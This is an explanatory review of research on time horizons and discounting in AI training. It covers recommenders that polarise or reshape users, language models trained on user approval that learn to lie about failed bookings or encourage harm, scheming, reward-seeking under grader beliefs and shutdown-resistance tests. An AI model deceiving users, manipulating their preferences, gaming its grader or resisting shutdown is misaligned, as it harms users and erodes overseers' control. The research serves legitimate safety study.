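Suppose a recommender shows a user one article today and one tomorrow, and receives a reward of 1 for each click. Today's article affects how likely the user is to click tomorrow.

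| Article shown today | Chance of a click today | Chance of a click tomorrow | Return at γ = 0 | Return at γ = 0.5 | Return at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary article | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| Clickbait, which reduces the user's trust | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| Article that makes the user easier to please | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 1.3 |

The recommender chooses clickbait if γ is below 1/3, the ordinary article if γ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and the article that changes the user if γ is above 2/3. If the third article had a 0.5 chance of a click today, the ordinary article would not be strictly best at any γ. If instead the change to the user were permanent, the third article would beat the ordinary one whenever γ was above 0.4, rather than 2/3.

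In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain that a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives the system more time to make up for any reward it gives up to influence people, but also makes it take account of later losses, such as a user's loss of trust. They note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

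### Recommenders that changed simulated users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) tested whether a far-sighted recommender would learn to polarise its users. The recommender made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and received a reward of 1 per click. Showing left-wing or right-wing users an article from the opposing side made them more likely to click on articles from their own side afterwards, an effect based loosely on studies of social media.

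The recommender used Q-learning with γ = 0.999 and trained on five types of user. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and showed them left-wing ones in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed mostly centrist articles to centrists, whose preferences it could not change. It used the same strategy on types of user it had not been trained on.

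A far-sighted agent can gain from this strategy because it loses clicks early and can recover them later. The most left-wing user in training started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for a right-wing one, so showing this user the right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks. If seeing that article raised the 40% chance to 44%, the recommender would need eight later left-wing recommendations to recover the loss. At the start of a session, the right-wing article would be worth showing only if γ was above about 0.89.

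Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simple rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with the most successful source. The rule earned a similar reward to the trained recommender, so deliberately polarising users brought little extra benefit, yet the recommender learned to do it each time they retrained it. The experiment shows that a recommender can learn this strategy when the effect exists, but not how strong the effect is in real users or how the strategy changes with γ.

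*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared short and long horizons by training recommenders with γ = 0 and γ = 0.99. The simulated users gradually adopted preferences they expected the recommender to satisfy. Users with certain preferences also chose more predictably, which made them easier to please.

The researchers measured how well the chosen items matched users' preferences at the time. They then scored the same items by users' original preferences, and by the preferences users would have developed with random recommendations. They used this last set of preferences as a rough substitute for how people's preferences would change without the recommender.

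| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by original preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender scored 31% higher than the myopic one when judged by users' current preferences, but its choices had no value when judged by their original preferences. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly. Setting γ to 0 removed the incentive to change users for later gain, but the recommender still influenced them.

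The penalty made all three scores count equally in training. The far-sighted recommender then matched users' original preferences best, probably because it could plan to avoid unwanted changes while the myopic one considered only the next step. A long horizon therefore helped once the reward accounted for the harm. However, the penalised systems had an advantage in this comparison because they had trained on the same measures the researchers used to judge them.

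Companies can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a neural network to infer them from past choices and predict how a new recommender would change them. A far-sighted recommender trained on these predictions with the penalty scored 15.5 in total with the original simulated users, compared with 3.4 for one trained without it. The network overestimated the unpenalized recommender's score at 7.2 but ranked the two correctly. The method requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and its penalty may discourage changes that users would welcome.

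### Training on immediate approval

In a later study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on approval from simulated users, in conversations of only one or two exchanges. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because they could not see the error. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who would approve of it.

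When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background information. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave the others appropriate advice. Adding safety training had little effect. Using other models to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Studies of real people also suggest that immediate approval is a poor guide to what benefits them. In experiments for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people talked to an AI model about personal conflicts. When the model flattered them, they rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again, but they were less willing to repair the conflict. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations for signs that an AI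 model might weaken a user's grasp of reality or independent judgement. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe signs more often than to conversations in general.

### Feedback after simulated consequences

A person who rates advice as soon as they receive it has to guess how it will turn out, so a chatbot can improve its rating by making that guess more optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to prevent this by simulating the outcome before asking for feedback.

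In the main task, a chatbot advised a shopper choosing between three products. The chatbot could see the products' features, but the shopper had to ask about them. During training, a larger language model played the shopper. In one version, the simulated shopper rated the chatbot right after the conversation. In the other, it decided what to buy and learned whether the product met its requirements before rating the chatbot.

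As a chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, shoppers' satisfaction rose but the value of their decisions fell below zero, so they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, a shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution, and this chatbot falsely said that two of the products had it. The chatbot trained on feedback given after the outcome correctly said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot with 200 people:

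| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied at first, so a company that looked only at immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots.

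The simulation doesn't have to be perfectly accurate for this to work. Liang and colleagues keep the simulation's prediction of the outcome independent of what the chatbot says, so the chatbot can't raise its score by making the prediction more optimistic. In the study with people, however, participants who didn't buy anything learned no more about the products, so their later ratings couldn't show that the chatbot had discouraged a good purchase.

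The shopping task has one clear outcome that follows soon after the advice. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events would need more elaborate simulations. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) uses simulated long-term consequences to improve language models' answers on several safety tests, and reports that its method won more than 70% of comparisons with the strongest alternative.

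### Measuring well-being over months

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that most training has the same weakness as immediate shopping ratings. By "alignment myopia" they mean relying on what people prefer in the moment and paying too little attention to long-term effects. This concerns what the feedback measures, so a model can have the problem even if its training uses γ = 1. They propose considering four aspects of well-being:

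| Aspect | Immediate benefit | Possible long-term cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Faster work with less effort | Weaker memory, judgement and expertise |
| Relationships | Advice and companionship | Withdrawal from other people |
| Emotions | Comfort at any time | Dependence and lower resilience |
| Identity and agency | Confidence and self-expression | Less trust in one's own judgement |

Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI first increased productivity but then gradually eroded expertise. They recommend drawing on studies that follow people over time, for instance through repeated diary entries. Such studies are hard to run on a large scale, and it is difficult to tell which changes in a person's life an AI model caused. They therefore call for new measures but don't offer one that developers could use as a reward today.

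Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest more specific outcomes, such as whether users regret a decision or make progress towards their goals. They want companies to offer an optional mode that aims at long-term well-being. Users could ask the model to act as a coach who challenges them, and could overrule its advice. This control would reduce the risk of a company imposing its own idea of a good life on them.

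The choice of measure matters as much as the horizon. Denton and colleagues point out that when recommender companies began to optimise for long-term value, they mostly measured it by whether people kept using the service. In the example of the three articles, this is like raising γ while still counting only clicks, which discourages clickbait but encourages the recommender to change its users.

### Looking ahead without planning ahead

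These proposals seem to conflict with myopic training. Denton, Anderson and Liang and their colleagues want feedback to reflect later consequences. Krueger and colleagues, who studied a simulated news recommender, and MONA's designers want to avoid rewarding a system for steering events towards a later payoff.

In a hypothetical example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant has learned to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health achieves this better than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up satisfied with an unhealthy diet that she would originally have rejected.

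The conflict becomes smaller if the evaluator looks far ahead but the training algorithm doesn't. In the example of the three articles, suppose an editor predicts how each article will affect the user over the next year and gives the ordinary one the highest score. A recommender that maximises only its score for the present article will choose it. Clickbait loses its advantage because the editor considers the harm, and the recommender gets no reward for preparing the user for tomorrow's article. MONA's approval reward works this way. In Liang and colleagues' similar method, the feedback covers what happens after the conversation, but the chatbot isn't rewarded for its success in later conversations.

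This works only if the system can't influence the evaluator's standards. A chatbot can't change whether a television has 8K resolution, but it may change what will satisfy the user a year later.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who scores conspiracy content −100 but would score it +100 if he became a conspiracy theorist. If Bob scores each item when he sees it, a recommender needs at least three steps to gain from converting him. If he scores everything at the end, one step is enough, because he has already changed by then. Late feedback can therefore reward manipulation even when the system plans only one step ahead.

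Using Bob's original preferences avoids this, but can prevent legitimate changes of mind. A therapy chatbot that always followed a patient's initial preferences might reinforce unhealthy beliefs that the patient would later have questioned. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. They find that each either risks harmful influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice. One cautious rule allows only influence that every possible version of the person would prefer to having no AI system, which in Bob's case leaves doing nothing as the recommender's only option.

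An independent evaluator could instead predict well-being without asking the user whom the system has changed, but it would need evidence about what helps people over months. Developers could collect that evidence from users of existing models. If they then repeatedly kept the models whose users reported the highest well-being, they would create a slow version of the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' tests. This selection could favour models that lead users to report higher well-being without improving their lives.

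Some harms also can't be seen in a single response. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) lists several that develop only over repeated use, including emotional dependence and persuasion spread so thinly that checks on individual sessions miss it. An evaluator might reasonably approve each of a hundred reassuring messages that together make someone dependent. To detect this, the evaluator could consider the earlier messages when judging the next one. If it gave a single score to the whole series, training would reward the model for planning across all hundred messages.

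## What time preferences language models show

A model that sends a user a hundred reassuring messages might be trying to make the user dependent, or it might just be answering each message as it comes. This depends partly on the model's learned time preference, which developers can't infer from the γ in their training code. Most researchers have tried to measure time preference by asking models to choose between less money soon and more money later.

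In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had language models write multiple-choice questions about AI behaviour. One set, an early test of time preference, checked whether a model would choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later. This kind of test measures how often a model chooses the immediate reward, which depends on the amounts and delays in the questions. Later researchers varied both to estimate a whole discount curve.

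### Fitting a curve to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later amount that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. For example, if that amount is $2,000 for a one-year delay, the model values money in a year half as much as money now.

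Mazeika and colleagues found that the hyperbolic formula 1/(1+kt) closely matched GPT-4o's choices, while a constant discount rate fitted them poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic curve fitted better as scale increased. They left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to give a curve, so this result covers only models with something like a stable preference.

The shape of a discount curve doesn't establish their conclusion that larger models place considerable weight on the future. A hyperbolic curve with k = 1 per month reduces the present value of $1,000 due in 60 months to $16, while a constant discount rate of 1% a month reduces it to about $550. The shape also doesn't show that a model would abandon its plans, just as it doesn't show this for people.

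Studies also disagree about how steeply models discount. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted hyperbolic curves to choices involving up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years. All the models it tested discounted more steeply than people do. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found the opposite with a standard questionnaire of 27 choices, which psychologists use to estimate k:

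| Who answered | k per day | Delay that halves the value of money |
|---|---|---|
| People with heroin dependence | 0.025 | 40 days |
| People in the control group | 0.013 | 77 days |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 days |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 625 days |
| A Claude model and a Gemini model | 0.0016 | 625 days |

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then used the same 27 questions to search for the later amount at which each Qwen model changed its choice, up to 20 times the immediate amount. Qwen3-4B changed its choice on 26 questions, and its median k was 0.018, about seven times its questionnaire score. Qwen3-8B changed its choice on only eight, and its median k was 0.057. Compared with people, whose figures come only from the questionnaire, Qwen3-4B looks much more patient on the questionnaire and slightly less patient in the search.

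When asked to reason before answering, Qwen3-4B changed its choice on only ten questions. In one case it still chose $31 today over $620 in a week, giving the reason that immediate money "can be useful for immediate needs or opportunities". When the researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer as someone with heroin dependence, it chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once, reasoning that waiting might help with impulse control.

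The thresholds implied very different values of k from one question to the next, which is evidence against a stable preference. The researchers treat it as a warning sign that a difference of one dollar could reverse a choice, but this is weaker evidence because any firm threshold produces a sudden switch somewhere.

### Wording, order and role

Larger models give steadier answers, but not on every question. Rios-Sialer and colleagues put 960 investment questions to each of 30 models. Each question offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. The table shows how often four models chose the ten-year option when the question included no deadline.

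| Model | Ten-year option listed second | Ten-year option listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |

Haiku chose the ten-year option 62% of the time overall, but most of this apparent mild preference for waiting was a preference for whichever option came second. Opus and GPT-5.4 favoured the later money in either position. That takes only modest patience, since anyone with a discount rate below about 17% a year would prefer even $100,000, the smallest later sum. GPT-5.4 took the $100,000 in 62.5% of cases and the two larger sums every time, so its choices at least depended on the amount.

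Other questions stated a time horizon. When it was between one and five years, only the six-month option paid out in time. Opus, Sonnet, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose that option almost every time, while a version of Qwen3-4B mostly picked whichever option was listed first. The Claude models seemed to follow a simple cutoff, choosing the six-month option for every horizon under ten years and almost always the other option at ten years. These questions test whether a model can use a horizon it is given, not how far ahead it looks without one.

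Telling a model what character to adopt can also change its answers. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models lists of eight choices, such as one between 19 cents now and 20 cents in four weeks. From the point where each model switched to the later payment, they calculated a discount factor, which could range from 0.62 to 0.95. They then told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini, both reasoning models, came close to moving across the full range. GPT-4o moved in the opposite direction from the instructions, Grok-3 gave the same answer every time, and a small Llama model's answers were scattered.

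DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini also became more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient in an imagined disaster. When Mazyaki and colleagues told them to act as an AI, they favoured later payments. These shifts may be good role-play, but they make it hard to say which discount factor is the model's own.

Models' time preferences also vary with emotional steering. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between money today and a larger later payment of about $25, $55 or $85. When the researchers steered several models towards sadness, a better return for waiting didn't consistently make the models more willing to wait.

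Researchers can also shift a model's time preference by changing its internal activity. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a set of layers in one Qwen model that influenced its choices between short-term and long-term options. Adding a suitable pattern of activity at one of these layers multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, without further training. At somewhat higher strengths, the model's text got worse.

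All these measurements rely on hypothetical choices. A language model doesn't spend the money, so it may be giving advice, predicting what a person would choose, or playing a part. It also gives up nothing by answering, whereas an agent that prepares for the future during a long task has less time for the task itself. Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations and agentic tasks for future work, so their results don't show whether a model that prefers $100,000 in ten years would make a similar sacrifice while carrying out a task.

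### Goals that end with the episode and goals that don't

Training with γ = 1 doesn't predict any of these curves over months and years, because rewards after the episode ends don't count and few training episodes last for months. A model's answers about money received in ten years probably come from the text it learned to imitate, or from a broader goal it acquired in training.

Carlsmith distinguishes goals that are only about what happens within the episode from goals about what happens beyond it. As with the agent rewarded for collecting gold coins for ten minutes, the reward may not determine which kind a model learns. A coding agent rewarded when a program passes a set of tests might learn only the goal of passing them, or it might learn the goal of making a program people can use for years, or of helping AI systems like itself gain influence.

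Training does put some pressure against goals that extend beyond the episode. Suppose the agent can give up a tenth of its reward now to make the program easier to maintain next year. If the reward doesn't measure maintainability, making this trade lowers the agent's score, and training weakens whatever led it to do so. An agent that cares only about the tests never makes the trade. This is a reason to expect training with γ = 1 to produce models that care about nothing after the episode.

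But the pressure acts on behaviour that loses reward, and a goal beyond the episode need not cause such behaviour. The agent may never have a chance to give up reward for that goal, or it may decline to because it understands that training changes models that score badly and it wants to keep its goal for later. Carlsmith calls it "scheming" when a model seeks reward in training as part of a plan to gain power afterwards. Such a model would have to be very patient, yet during training it could behave exactly like one whose concerns end with the episode.

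### Does reinforcement learning teach models to seek reward?

A model's goal within an episode could be the reward itself. Redwood Research describes the classic reward-seeker as an AI whose goal is high reward on the current episode. This goal fits any task with a grader, so a model could keep it across environments.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on their beliefs about what is rewarded by their grader, the automated process that scores their output. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and company leaders prefer honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. If the copies then behave differently, each favouring what its own grader rewards, their beliefs about the grader must be influencing them.

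The researchers used training documents because a model might disbelieve a strange claim in a prompt or recognise it as a test. They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. To finish one task, the model had to break an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
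|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke fewer promises than the earlier one when it believed that the grader valued honesty, and far more when it believed the grader valued finishing. On 14 coding evaluations, the models also sided with the grader more as the run went on, on average, though the strength of the trend varied. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and company leaders, behaviour changed comparatively little over the run.

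Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. Beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 points in a version that had learned to cheat on tests for reward. Højmark and colleagues did not train that version, so it was an independent check on their method.

The models' growing sensitivity to the grader doesn't show whether their horizon is one episode or much longer. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may pursue the grader's approval for its own sake, or to avoid modification so that it can pursue some other goal later. Either model would side with the grader in their tests.

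Two pieces of theoretical work suggest that more varied training favors reward-seeking. If a model trains on 1,000 episodes from one environment, a habit that works only there can earn reward in all of them. If the episodes are split equally among 100 environments, such a habit can earn reward in only ten, while working out what the grader rewards can help in every episode. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety made reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end of training, even when it was rare at the start.

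In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. They tested it on several training procedures and models. Researchers could in principle also apply it to patience if they could reliably recognise patience in a model's behaviour.

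### Models that avoided shutdown

Shutdown tests measure what models do rather than what they say they would choose. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model was informed that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems.

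The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if this interrupted its task, and 2% of the time when told that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

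Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version. The test used a stricter measure of compliance. The model had to immediately make the request that triggered the shutdown, and pausing to save its answers counted as a failure.

| What the researchers told Gemini | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
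| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had finished the task | 100% |

The last three versions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind concludes that the models were mostly trying to finish a task that conflicted with an ambiguous instruction. Gemini's written reasoning supports this conclusion, because when it failed to comply despite the warning, it referred to finishing the task or saving its progress. Its reasoning also often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The follow-up didn't include Grok 4, the model that had resisted shutdown most, and the researchers don't expect their wording to work in every setting.

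A reader objected that theorists had predicted exactly this kind of reasoning, in which a model avoids shutdown to finish a task, and that a clear instruction outweighs the reasoning without removing it. One of the researchers replied that the results fit a narrow version of that prediction, in which the model protects the particular task it has been given, and offer no further evidence of a general tendency to preserve itself.

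Neither test varied the models' training horizon or discount factor, so neither can show that patience caused the resistance. Very little patience would have been enough, since even an agent with a low γ gains by resisting if resistance has no downside. The models complied fully after the task was over, as one would expect if their goals ended with the episode. One would also expect this from a model that simply follows clear instructions, or from one that has longer-term goals and suspects a test.

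### An experiment that could isolate patience

To test whether patience affects resistance to shutdown, researchers could train several copies of one model on the same long tasks, varying only γ and applying it once per action rather than once per token. They could then let each copy give up some reward to postpone a scheduled shutdown. If postponing required no sacrifice, it wouldn't distinguish patient agents from impatient ones. The instructions would also have to permit postponement, since a clear order to shut down might eliminate resistance in every copy.

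If each further action earns 1 point, starting with the next one, and the copies really learned the discount factors used in training, they should pay at most the following amounts:

| Further actions gained | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.9 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 63 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 9.0 | 99 | 1,000 |

Offering 100 further actions in exchange for 50 points would therefore separate γ = 0.9 from the other two, and asking for 80 points would separate γ = 0.99 from γ = 1. The researchers would need several training runs for each γ, because copies can differ by chance. They would also need to check that the copies were equally good at the tasks, since a copy that planned badly might fail to trade points for more time even if it valued the time.

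The researchers could also train a second set of copies with γ = 1 and episodes of different lengths, then offer rewards that arrive after an episode would usually end. A copy whose goals stop at the end of the episode should give up nothing to get these rewards. Højmark and colleagues' method might help here too. One set of invented documents could describe a grader that stops counting results when the task ends, and another could describe a grader that counts them for a further month. If only the second set made a model give something up for later results, the model would be following its beliefs about the grader and not a long-term goal of its own.

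Researchers could also give every copy the money questionnaires to test whether stated choices predict behavior. Copies trained with γ = 0.9 might refuse to give up 50 points for more time, yet still prefer $100,000 in ten years to a smaller sum sooner, because they learned to answer such questions from human text.
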